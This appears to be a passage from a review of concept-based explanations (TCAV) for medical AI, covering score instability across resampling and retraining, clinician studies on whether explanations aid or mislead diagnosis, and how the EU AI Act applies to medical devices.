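Rahman and colleagues designed the paired pictures after this failure. They set the new rules before running the tests, but they already knew what had gone wrong the first time.

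Another limitation is that a model, rather than a dermatologist, labelled the signs in the training pictures for the 16 networks. Its predictions also guided the picture generator, so the audit could have succeeded because the networks and the generator shared mistakes. The researchers repeated the audit with labels from a second model. The audit found the correct sign in all 12 networks, but there were too few suitable pictures to test regression structures. The second model had also learned from the same expert-labelled pictures as the first, and on a separate collection it was barely better than guessing at telling an atypical pigment network from a typical one. The researchers didn't run TCAV on these 12 networks.

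The generator also failed to change one sign at a time. Turning up pigmentation increased the second model's measure of veil by 7.2 standard deviations and its measure of pigmentation by only 3.2. The study's main finding was that turning up pigmentation raised the logit in all 15 melanoma networks trained on one collection and all six trained on another, but part of this effect came from colour and other changes. The generated pictures were only 128 by 128 pixels, and no dermatologist checked whether they showed the intended signs.

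A much simpler method did as well as the audit on the 16 networks. It fitted a linear model to predict each network's logit from the measured signs and colours of real pictures, and the correct sign had the largest weight every time. But on the real melanoma networks, the linear model indicated that the presence of regression structures lowers the melanoma logit, while the generated pictures indicated that it raises the logit. The researchers couldn't explain the difference.

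Pairing the pictures removed most of the correlation between signs, which made the test easier for the linear model and probably for TCAV too. Real melanoma networks learn from pictures in which suspicious signs occur together, so TCAV may well be right about which signs they use less often than 11 times in 16.

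## Whether a repeated analysis gives the same answer

A TCAV score can change when the analyst draws new random comparison examples or when the developer retrains the network. Any change caused by new examples is noise, because the network is the same. Retraining produces a different network, so a different score may be correct.

### New random examples

Wenkmann and Garreau warn that an analyst may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next by drawing different random examples. To find out how quickly this noise shrinks, they kept the concept examples fixed and increased the number of random examples, N. They measure a vector's variability as the sum of the variances of its entries, which is zero only if every run gives the same vector.

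For logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, they prove that, under mild assumptions,

√N (w_N − w_∞) → a normal distribution with mean 0

Here w_N is the list of weights from N random examples, and w_∞ is the list that the weights approach as N grows. The gap between them shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and the variance of w_N shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Using ten times as many random examples therefore cuts the variance to a tenth and the typical gap to about a third. Conceptual sensitivities follow the same rule because each is a weighted sum of the concept activation vector's entries.

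Wenkmann and Garreau tested this on photographs, a table of personal data, film reviews, and models that combine pictures with text. They raised N from 10 to 300 and computed 50 vectors at each step. The variance fell roughly as 1/N in all four cases, but some methods fit this rule much better than others. Under the rule, going from 10 to 300 examples should cut the variance by 97%. At one layer of a ResNet50, their fitted curves imply a cut of 95% for the difference of means, 86% for logistic regression and only 37% for TCAV's default support vector machine. Perhaps training the support vector machine adds more randomness.

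Fixing the concept examples also hides part of the noise, because both the concept and comparison examples add to the variance of a difference-of-means vector. If an analyst has 50 of each and both sets vary equally, repeated runs with the same concept examples show only half of the variance. The other half would remain even with unlimited comparison examples. Wenkmann and Garreau found that adding concept examples also made the vectors more stable. A second team that collects its own pictures of irregular streaks should therefore expect its result to differ from the original team's by more than the original 500 runs suggest.

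### Why the score can jump

Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score often falls at first and then levels off, even while the vector continues to settle. This happens because TCAV counts only signs.

The earlier worked example had the CAV (1, 0) and four inputs with the gradients (0.4, −0.2), (0.1, 0.5), (−0.05, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.1). Suppose new random examples turn the vector slightly:

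| Vector | Sensitivities of the four inputs | Average sensitivity | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned 10 degrees towards (0, 1) | 0.36, 0.19, 0.003, 0.21 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Original, (1, 0) | 0.40, 0.10, −0.05, 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Turned 12 degrees the other way | 0.43, −0.006, −0.11, 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The first turn raises the sensitivity for the third input to just above zero, and the second lowers the sensitivity for the second input to just below zero. The average sensitivity hardly changes, but the score goes from all of the inputs to half of them.

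Turns can be much larger in practice. In the melanoma audit by Nicolson and colleagues, two vectors computed for the same sign using different comparison pictures were about 65 to 71 degrees apart. But the two-dimensional example probably exaggerates the effect on the score, because in a layer with 100,000 activations, much of a turn may be in directions that don't affect the logit.

Whether more examples help depends on how close the true sensitivity is to zero. If the noise follows a bell curve, the chance that an input's estimated sensitivity is positive is

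Φ(√N μ/σ)

Here μ is the true sensitivity, σ/√N is the standard deviation of the estimate, and Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If μ is 0.02 times σ, the chance is 58% with 100 examples and 98% with 10,000. If μ is zero, the chance is 50% however many examples the analyst collects. Wenkmann and Garreau call inputs with sensitivities near zero "borderline points". Their errors don't cancel out, because all the inputs share one vector, so many of the sensitivities can change sign together.

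When only a weighted sum follows the layer, the class score has the same gradient for every input, so a tiny change in the concept vector's direction can reverse the result for the whole class.

The size of the problem varies a lot. Wenkmann and Garreau's fitted curve for logistic regression implies that a single run's score has a standard deviation of about 0.04 at the ResNet50 layer with 300 random examples, which is tolerable. The standard deviation is 0.15 at one layer of the film review network, but using the difference of means instead lowers it to 0.04 there.

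That comparison supports the argument by Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) in *E-TCAV* that much of the instability comes from the choice of classifier. They recommend the difference of means, which they tested on five datasets, including one of skin lesions. They also suggest using the layer just before the logits as a quick substitute for the few layers before it, since agreement between the layers' scores was mostly above 0.75. But they define agreement as 1 minus the average difference between the scores, so 0.75 means the scores differ by 0.25 on average. That difference is too large to ignore, given the disagreements between layers that Nicolson and colleagues found.

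### A graded score

α-TCAV, the method of Schnoor and colleagues, replaces the count of positive signs with an average:

α-TCAV score = average of Φ(αS(x)) over the class inputs

S(x) is the conceptual sensitivity, and α sets how sharply the score distinguishes positive from negative sensitivities. An input with zero sensitivity contributes 0.5, and one far above zero contributes almost 1. A very large α gives the ordinary TCAV score, while an α near zero gives a score of about 0.5 whatever the sensitivities are. With α = 10, the three vectors in the table score 0.87, 0.78 and 0.64, compared with ordinary TCAV scores of 1.00, 0.75 and 0.50.

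Schnoor and colleagues derive two values of α from the bell-curve model:

- α† = √N/σ, which is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the estimated sensitivity. Φ(α†S) is then the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, if every value was equally plausible beforehand.
- α* = α†/√(s − 1), which gives the same expected score as splitting the examples into s equal batches, computing a vector from each and averaging the scores. Its variance is never larger than that of the batch average, and it is about a third smaller for a neutral concept.

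For example, an input with a sensitivity of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 1 to the ordinary count. It adds 0.84 with α†, and 0.69 with α* and five batches.

Neither choice removes the noise for a concept that makes no difference. For one input with a true sensitivity of zero, the model implies the following spread between repeated analyses:

| Method | Standard deviation of the input's score |
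|---|---|
| Sign count, one vector | 0.50 |
| Sign count, average of five batches | 0.22 |
| α-TCAV with α* for five batches | 0.18 |
| α-TCAV with α† | 0.29 |

These figures stay the same however many examples the analyst uses, because α rises as the noise falls. With α†, a neutral input is equally likely to score anything between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.9 from one input is weak evidence that the concept matters.

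The noise also differs between inputs, so Schnoor and colleagues calculate a separate α for each one. This is fairly easy for a difference-of-means vector. The analyst takes the dot product of the input's gradient with each example's activations, computes the variance of these products within each set, divides each variance by the number of examples in its set, and adds the two. The square root of this sum is the standard deviation.

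Because of this scaling, the graded score measures an effect only relative to its noise. If all the gradients were a thousand times smaller, the sensitivities and their standard deviations would shrink by the same factor and the score wouldn't change. So α-TCAV probably wouldn't have fixed the problem Rahman and colleagues found with shuffled melanoma labels, where tiny gradients produced high scores.

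### One vector or many

Schnoor and colleagues advise analysts to use all their examples to compute one vector. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend this only when the vector itself must be stable, for instance to remove a shortcut. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend averaging the scores from several runs with fewer examples each, because averaging s independent runs divides the variance by s.

Splitting the examples into batches makes each vector noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. Suppose the true sensitivity is one standard deviation above zero when the analyst uses all the examples. A single vector then gives a positive sign 84% of the time. With five batches, each vector does so only 67% of the time, for an expected score of 0.67. The average is steadier, but it understates how consistent the effect is.

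The two recommendations are compatible because they apply to different scores. An analyst who counts signs should still average several runs. One who uses the graded score can get the same expected result from a single vector with less noise. However, the proof assumes that the analyst knows the covariance exactly, and in practice the analyst has to estimate it from the examples.

Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs, with ten attributes, ten species and three networks. For each setting they drew new examples 250 times, using a total of 40, 160 or 400 each time. α* gave the least variable scores and closely matched the average of five batches, while the ordinary count gave the most variable scores. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so someone who only wants to know which concept scores highest would gain little from α*.

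The experiment also shows that a score can become steadier without becoming more accurate. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a vector computed from all the photographs may partly represent the species. The researchers therefore made a second reference vector by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaging the differences. As the number of examples grew, the variance of every score fell, but the error against this second reference rose slightly for some graded scores, because the added examples gave a more precise estimate of a direction that was partly wrong.

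### Five trainings of one ECG network

None of these methods deals with retraining. In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (August 2026) trained the same network five times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the training data. The network detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second pieces of ECG. The data were 84 recordings of about a day each, and the original network had an area under the curve of 0.976 on new patients.

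They tested three concepts at three layers: irregular timing of the heartbeats, abnormal beats, and distance in time from a change of rhythm. To stop the vectors from simply representing atrial fibrillation, they built them only from pieces of ECG without it. For each network, concept and layer, they computed 200 vectors from fresh samples and compared the scores with those of random vectors. These are the numbers of networks with a significant effect in each direction:

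| Concept | Layer | Positive | Negative | Not significant | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | 5 | 0 | 0 | Replicates |
| Irregular timing | Middle | 2 | 2 | 1 | Reverses |
| Irregular timing | Final | 3 | 0 | 2 | Inconclusive |
| Abnormal beats | Early | 5 | 0 | 0 | Replicates |
| Abnormal beats | Middle | 3 | 2 | 0 | Reverses |
| Abnormal beats | Final | 4 | 0 | 1 | Inconclusive |
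| Distance from rhythm change | Early | 2 | 3 | 0 | Reverses |
| Distance from rhythm change | Middle | 0 | 4 | 1 | Replicates |
| Distance from rhythm change | Final | 2 | 2 | 1 | Reverses |

The study counts three of the nine pairs as replicated, four as reversed and two as inconclusive. But under its own rule, a replication requires a significant effect in all five networks, and the middle-layer result for distance from a rhythm change wasn't significant in the original network. That pair should probably count as inconclusive, leaving two replicated and three inconclusive.

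The rule flags reversals easily, because a single retrained network with a significant effect in the opposite direction to the original is enough, while a replication needs all five to agree. If a concept had the same direction in nine trainings out of ten, and every result was significant, the rule would still report a reversal 41% of the time. Jennah and colleagues checked a stricter version that requires two networks with a reversed effect, and all four reversals remained. With 200 vectors, even a small effect can be significant, so some reversals may be between scores only slightly above and slightly below those of random vectors.

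This small case study used one network design and one set of recordings. Jennah and colleagues say that five training runs are enough to show that reversals can happen, but not how often. Other researchers should still take the result seriously, because studies of medical networks usually report scores, such as those for AiTiALVSD, from a single trained network.

### Noise or a different network

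Using new random examples is unlikely to have caused these reversals, because each result summarises 200 vectors. The two remaining explanations are that the networks use the concept in opposite ways, or that the vectors picked up different unwanted properties in different networks.

Two about equally accurate networks can use a sign in opposite ways. Suppose irregular pigment (p) and varied colour (c), each coded 1 if present and 0 if absent, nearly always occur together in the training pictures. One network computes its melanoma logit as 3p − c, and another as −p + 3c. Both give 2 when the signs occur together and 0 when neither is present, so their accuracy is almost the same. But pigment raises the first logit and lowers the second, so a TCAV score for pigment of 1 in the first network and 0 in the second would both be correct. The difference would matter for the rare patient with irregular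 pigment alone, whose logit would be 3 in the first network and −1 in the second.

Medical networks that are equally accurate overall can still disagree about individual patients. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 networks for each combination of five medical imaging tasks and four designs, changing only the starting weights of the last layer. All but two of the 1,000 networks were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best of their group. Yet networks in the same group disagreed about the diagnosis on 1.2% of images (blood cells) to 50% (breast ultrasound), depending on the task and design. We shouldn't expect explanations to match between networks whose predictions differ.

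Saliency maps also change after retraining. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained ten ECG networks for each of nine diagnoses and compared 12 ways of making saliency maps. For most methods, maps of the same ECG from two networks trained for the same diagnosis had an average correlation of only 0.41 to 0.65. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several slightly altered copies of the input, was the most consistent, at 0.82. But its maps still somewhat resembled the originals after the researchers replaced all of a network's trained weights with random ones. Part of its consistency therefore seems to come from the ECG itself and not from anything the networks learned.

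Not every change in TCAV scores comes from a difference between the networks. In Rahman and colleagues' melanoma classifiers, TCAV results agreed poorly between seeds, but a linear model of the same networks' outputs gave almost identical results (a rank correlation of 0.976). The networks were probably more alike than their TCAV scores suggested.

Analysts can separate the two sources of change by varying them one at a time. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) does this for SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the input features. The paper uses one random seed for training and another for the explanation's background examples. For TCAV, an analyst could score each of five networks with 20 sets of examples. Large differences within one network would be noise. If the scores differed consistently between networks, the analyst would need a further test, such as making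 the heartbeats in an ECG less regular and recording whether each network's logit rises or falls. Jennah and colleagues didn't do this, so we don't know which of their four reversals were real.

A hospital that uses one unchanging network mainly needs to know whether the explanation is right for that network. A reversal when the network is trained again doesn't make that explanation wrong. The reversal matters if the developer claims that this kind of network generally relies on irregular timing, or retrains the product and keeps the old explanation. After retraining, the developer has to compute the scores again.

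## Whether explanations help or mislead clinicians

Hardly anyone has tested whether concept activation vectors help doctors or mislead them. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging AI. Only three used testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), and none of them was among the 11 that considered safety, meaning whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting a model's mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from heat maps, similar pictures and text written by language models. It is relevant to concept vectors only if doctors react to concept vectors in much the same way as to these other explanations.

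### Five gastroenterologists judge TCAV scores

The closest study is by Storås and colleagues, whose network classifies images of the gut as normal or abnormal. Five experienced gastroenterologists looked at several kinds of explanation and answered nine questions about them. They didn't diagnose anything, so the study records their opinions of the explanations but not their diagnostic performance.

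Three of the five doctors liked the TCAV scores and two didn't. Opinions of the Grad-CAM heat maps were similar, with three positive, one mixed and one negative. The doctors also disagreed about what they would want to use. One chose Grad-CAM, and another chose either Grad-CAM or heat maps for single concepts, depending on the task. A third preferred typical pictures with their main concepts, a fourth wanted TCAV scores together with both kinds of heat map, and the fifth wanted no explanations during procedures. These answers don't support Ud Din and colleagues' statement that the doctors explicitly preferred concept-based explanations to gradient-based ones.

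The TCAV scores matched medical expectations, but the finding that instruments didn't matter was probably wrong. When Storås and colleagues pasted endoscope tubes into images without them, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 78.3% on abnormal images and rose from 94.9% to 96.7% on normal ones. Some of the pasted tubes may have covered a polyp, but the rise on normal images suggests that the network also treats a tube as a sign that nothing is wrong. Doctors could check the scores against medical knowledge, but they couldn't tell from the scores whether the network ignored instruments.

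### Clinical terms beside a melanoma diagnosis

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) measured diagnoses rather than opinions. In the study, 76 dermatologists each classified 16 skin pictures, half melanomas and half harmless moles. They first saw the pictures with only the AI's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they saw the same pictures with an explanation added, which named a dermatological characteristic and outlined where the network had found it. These explanations didn't come from CAVs, because the network had learned the characteristics from pictures that dermatologists had annotated, but a doctor using CAVs might see something similar.

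The explanations raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Each dermatologist assessed 16 pictures, so the gain was less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

The explanations always came in the second round, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or greater care. Chanda and colleagues think memory had little effect, because doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. However, the research cited for this is about radiology.

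As Jacovi and Goldberg argue, better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Here, the network had separate outputs for the diagnosis and the characteristics, so, unlike in a concept bottleneck model, its diagnosis didn't have to depend on the characteristic it displayed. The main results also don't separate the pictures the AI got right from those it got wrong, so we can't tell whether the explanations made its mistakes easier to catch.

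The amount of explanation may matter. Chanda and colleagues showed only the explanation that the network was most confident about. In an earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), the group had shown all of them. Accuracy didn't improve significantly that time, but the dermatologists became more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the AI more. This combination is worrying because it can encourage automation bias.

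### Heat maps of a biased model

A good test of an explanation is whether it helps people reject bad advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and had to decide whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see the AI's predictions with heat maps on the chest X-rays, and the other 231 to see the predictions alone.

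Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heat maps. The researchers also showed the clinicians models they had deliberately trained to be biased, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that heat maps didn't help the clinicians recover, even though the maps highlighted irrelevant features such as bone density.

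The heat maps seem to have been faithful, since they marked the bones the model was using to estimate age, but many clinicians didn't conclude that they should ignore the prediction. A concept vector might have worked better, because the words "low bone density" beside a diagnosis of pneumonia are harder to overlook than a coloured patch on the spine. Nobody has tested this, and it would work only if the developer had thought of bone density as a possible concept.

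Doctors' own opinions are a poor guide to whether an explanation affects them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients. The AI's suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but explaining which features most affected the suggestions didn't make them more influential. The doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness had no relation to whether the explanations changed their prescriptions. This weakens the evidence from questionnaires, including the one about TCAV.

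### Lay people and primary care physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting AI advice. People saw the model's prediction and confidence alone, or with a heat map, similar pictures with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process pictures. Ghassemi, one of the senior researchers, had earlier argued for validating medical AI instead of explaining it. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

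In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 pictures showed melanoma or a harmless mole. For everyone, the AI was right about ten pictures and wrong about two. Accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of advice:

| Advice | All pictures | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
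| With a heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar pictures | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every addition to the AI's prediction made people more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. Written explanations had the largest effect in both cases, and led to the highest overall accuracy only because the AI was usually right. If these effects stayed the same, people would be less accurate with written explanations than with the prediction alone when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. A good model can fall below that for certain patients. For example, the skin cancer network described at the start correctly cleared only 46% of harmless moles marked with surgical ink.

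The written explanations used dermatological terms. When the classifier wrongly called a mole a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half didn't match the other, and mentioned the mole's colour and border. GPT-4V was justifying another model's prediction, so its text didn't show how the classifier had reached the diagnosis. Concept labels could mislead people in a similar way, because "irregular border" sounds medical even if the vector behind it doesn't represent borders.

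In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing their three most likely diagnoses for each of 12 skin pictures, drawn from a pool of 34 conditions. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Written explanations helped least, improving accuracy by 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone, though the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.27). But physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with written explanations than without AI.

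Wrong advice had no detectable effect on the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise made them resilient, and Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), reports that clinicians caught the AI's errors. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the accuracy of a group that is right 11.5% of the time can't fall much, and a doctor who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one gets the same score.

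Medical students provide a better comparison. Xu and colleagues gave 320 students the same task as the physicians, and the students relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Expertise therefore probably offers some protection, but that protection depends on how the advice is presented. Half of the participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's first. Seeing the AI's diagnosis first, with a written explanation, raised by 19 percentage points the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right. This was the largest increase for any kind of advice.

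### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

Some trials have found clearer benefits for doctors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave them 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the other three received advice from GPT-4, an older language model. Of those three, one received a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another received a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, and the third received step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

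Radiologists were most accurate with step-by-step reasoning, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than without AI, 7.2 points higher than with the brief answer and 9.7 points higher than with the list. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to follow the AI's advice.

But part of the improvement came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it gave a brief answer. When Spitzer and colleagues included only cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally good or bad in all three formats, clinicians' accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the brief answer, and they found no significant effect. However, this comparison leaves out the cases where the format made the most difference to GPT-4, and another analysis that adjusted for its errors still favoured step-by-step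 reasoning. The explanations probably helped, but less than the main result suggests.

The reasoning probably didn't help radiologists catch errors either. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the brief answer. They followed it 80.0% of the time with the list of alternatives, perhaps because seeing five named options discouraged them from thinking of a sixth.

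*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) also found a benefit from explanations, but it tested only cases where the AI's advice was correct. In such a study, anything that makes people follow the AI more often will look helpful. The written explanations in the dermatology experiment would have looked excellent if Xu and colleagues had left out the two pictures that the AI got wrong.

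### Six tests of safety

The 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review give a favourable picture of how clinicians feel about explanations. Of the 33 studies that directly measured understanding, 25 found a positive effect, as did 24 of the 33 that measured trust. Safety looks different. Only 11 studies considered it and only six tested it, for example by including cases that the AI got wrong:

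| Explanation | Clinicians | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for and against a diagnosis | 10 | Positive |
| Similar past cases | 16 | Positive |
| Several formats, including SHAP | 10 | Negative |
| Increasingly detailed information about a breast tumour | 28 | Negative |
| Coloured saliency maps | 16 | None |
| Scores for named attributes, with typical examples | 6 | Mixed |

Both positive results came from formats designed to make doctors compare possibilities before deciding. In one of the negative studies, clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time, even though the researchers had included cases that it misclassified. In the other, more detailed explanations made diagnoses less accurate.

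The mixed result is the most relevant to concept vectors, because the explanation scored attributes that doctors can name. It made the six clinicians more confident in the AI's predictions, both correct and incorrect. Six people are too few to settle the question, and about two-thirds of the 51 studies had ten clinicians or fewer. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the studies as having a low risk of bias.

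Studies with clinicians give some reason for optimism about concept-based explanations. In one study, seven radiologists reading prostate scans reported better understanding and more trust with interactive concept explanations, and graded the scans more accurately. Ten radiologists in another study had rated heat maps for prostate scans poorly. In a third, 46 clinicians at six hospitals found explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in about three-quarters of fetal ultrasound scans. These results justify further testing of concept explanations, but none of the three studies tested whether doctors would notice a wrong explanation.

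### From most melanomas to one patient

TCAV could also mislead clinicians about individual diagnoses, a problem these studies didn't examine. Suppose a developer reports a score of 0.9 for "irregular streaks" and the class "melanoma", and the software displays "irregular streaks are important to this model" beside each melanoma diagnosis. A dermatologist could easily take this as the reason for the diagnosis in front of them, which may be wrong even if the vector represents the concept perfectly.

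The patient may be one of the exceptions, which may be far more common among flagged patients than among the melanomas used to calculate the score. TCAV calculates the score from pictures of actual melanomas, while the dermatologist sees pictures that the network has flagged as melanomas, including false alarms. Suppose the network flags 50 melanomas and 100 harmless moles. A step towards streaks raises the melanoma logit for 45 of the melanomas but only 30 of the moles, because the network flagged most of the moles for some other reason, such as ink. The displayed sentence then fits half of the 150 flagged patients, and only 30% of the false alarms.

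The sensitivity to streaks can be positive even for a mole that has none, because a step towards streaks in the network's activations can still raise the logit. A dermatologist who has just read about streaks may look for them and give too much weight to a faint line.

The class score is the same for every patient with the same predicted diagnosis, so it can't help a doctor tell a correct melanoma prediction from an incorrect one. If the score affects whether the doctor accepts the diagnosis, it will probably make both kinds of prediction seem more credible.

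This is an argument, not an experimental finding. The closest evidence is the zebra experiment by Schrouff and colleagues, in which class-wide scores didn't help people predict a network's answers for single pictures. The participants were machine learning practitioners and weren't making a diagnosis.

A trial with stored skin pictures could test the argument without putting patients at risk. Researchers would need to know the right explanation for each picture, so they could use networks trained to detect one known sign, as Rahman and colleagues did, and confirm the sign's effect by editing the pictures. A harmless mole with irregular pigment, for example, would then produce a wrong diagnosis with a known cause. They would randomly assign dermatologists to three groups:

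- The AI's diagnosis alone.
- The diagnosis with a TCAV score for the whole class.
- The diagnosis with a concept explanation for that picture, which would be correct for half of the pictures and incorrect for the rest, chosen at random.

The third group should see both correct and incorrect explanations, because doctors who saw only incorrect ones would soon learn to ignore them. Some incorrect explanations should name a sign that isn't in the picture, an error a dermatologist can notice. Others should name a visible sign that the network ignores, an error nobody can detect by looking at the skin. All the dermatologists should record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, so the researchers can count how often the advice changes a right answer to a wrong one.

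The main outcome would be how often dermatologists accept the AI's wrong diagnoses. In the radiology study, this happened about 30% of the time with a brief answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%, the trial would need about 350 decisions on wrong diagnoses for each condition. If each dermatologist saw six wrong diagnoses, that would take about 60 people in each of the first two groups and 120 in the third. The trial would actually need somewhat more people, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike.

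If dermatologists accepted the AI's wrong diagnoses equally often with correct and incorrect concept explanations, the content of the explanations wouldn't be helping them catch errors. If they accepted more wrong diagnoses when shown the class score than when shown the diagnosis alone, that would be experimental evidence for the argument against showing the score at the bedside. If the score neither made them accept more wrong diagnoses nor made them less accurate when the AI was right, it would be harmless but useless to them.

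## What the law requires of developers of medical AI

Neither EU nor US law requires developers of medical AI to calculate a TCAV score. The most relevant rules on explanations are in the EU's AI Act, and they don't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Other laws already limit what a company may claim about its product.

### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but regulators can enforce each duty only from the date it starts to apply, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of these dates.

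| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are interacting with an AI system, such as a patient chatbot | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk products covered by Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

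The EU postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

The first duty in the table already applies to both companies that sell medical networks and hospitals that use them. They could meet it partly by teaching staff what a concept score means, but the law doesn't require this. The Omnibus also clarified that they needn't guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

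Some medical networks may never have to follow the high-risk rules. If a device is on the EU market before 2 August 2028, the rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a model by then can keep selling that model. The amended article has no rule on whether retraining a network counts as a significant change, although retraining can reverse a concept score. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, which could affect public hospitals if they count as public authorities.

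### How a medical device becomes high-risk

According to the European Commission's text of *Article 6*, a product's AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions:

- The system is itself a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or is a safety component of such a product.
- That product needs a conformity assessment by a third party before it goes on the market.

The Medical Device Regulation is one of the listed laws. For medical devices, the third party is a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check products.

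The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat software as a product in its own right if a company sells it independently, it has its own purpose and one of the listed laws regulates it directly. A melanoma network sold as diagnostic software would qualify. Under the guidelines, the AI Act doesn't change a product's risk class, so whether the network is high-risk depends on its class under device law. The Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, where a notified body has to be involved. Most of the diagnostic networks discussed so far would therefore be high-risk if companies sold them in the EU.

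Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) describes a December 2025 European Commission proposal that would lower the risk class of some software. If a device moved to a class that doesn't require assessment by a notified body, it would no longer be high-risk under the AI Act, and the Act's rules on interpretable output wouldn't apply to it. The European Parliament and the Council were still considering the proposal in mid-2026.

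An explanation tool sold as an add-on to another company's device is harder to classify. If it uses AI and its wrong explanations could lead doctors to miss melanomas, it would probably count as a safety component, because the definition includes systems whose failure would endanger health, and the draft guidelines treat incorrect output as a kind of failure. Its developer might call it user assistance, but the Omnibus excludes user assistance systems from the definition only if they are used solely for its non-safety aspects.

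Notified bodies, which are independent of the developer, will check whether a device meets the AI Act's requirements as part of their ordinary assessment. From August 2028, they will therefore examine a new network's instructions and its arrangements for human oversight. The Omnibus does not require them to test whether an explanation is faithful.

### Article 13 and interpretable output

The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use it, such as hospitals) to interpret its output and use it appropriately.

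This doesn't necessarily mean showing how the network reached its output. A hospital could interpret a result from AiTiALVSD, the heart test described earlier, if it knew the threshold for high risk, how often results above the threshold are wrong, and for which patients the test is less accurate.

The system also needs instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must include:

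- the system's purpose
- its tested accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it
- its performance for specific groups of people, when appropriate
- its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, "where applicable"
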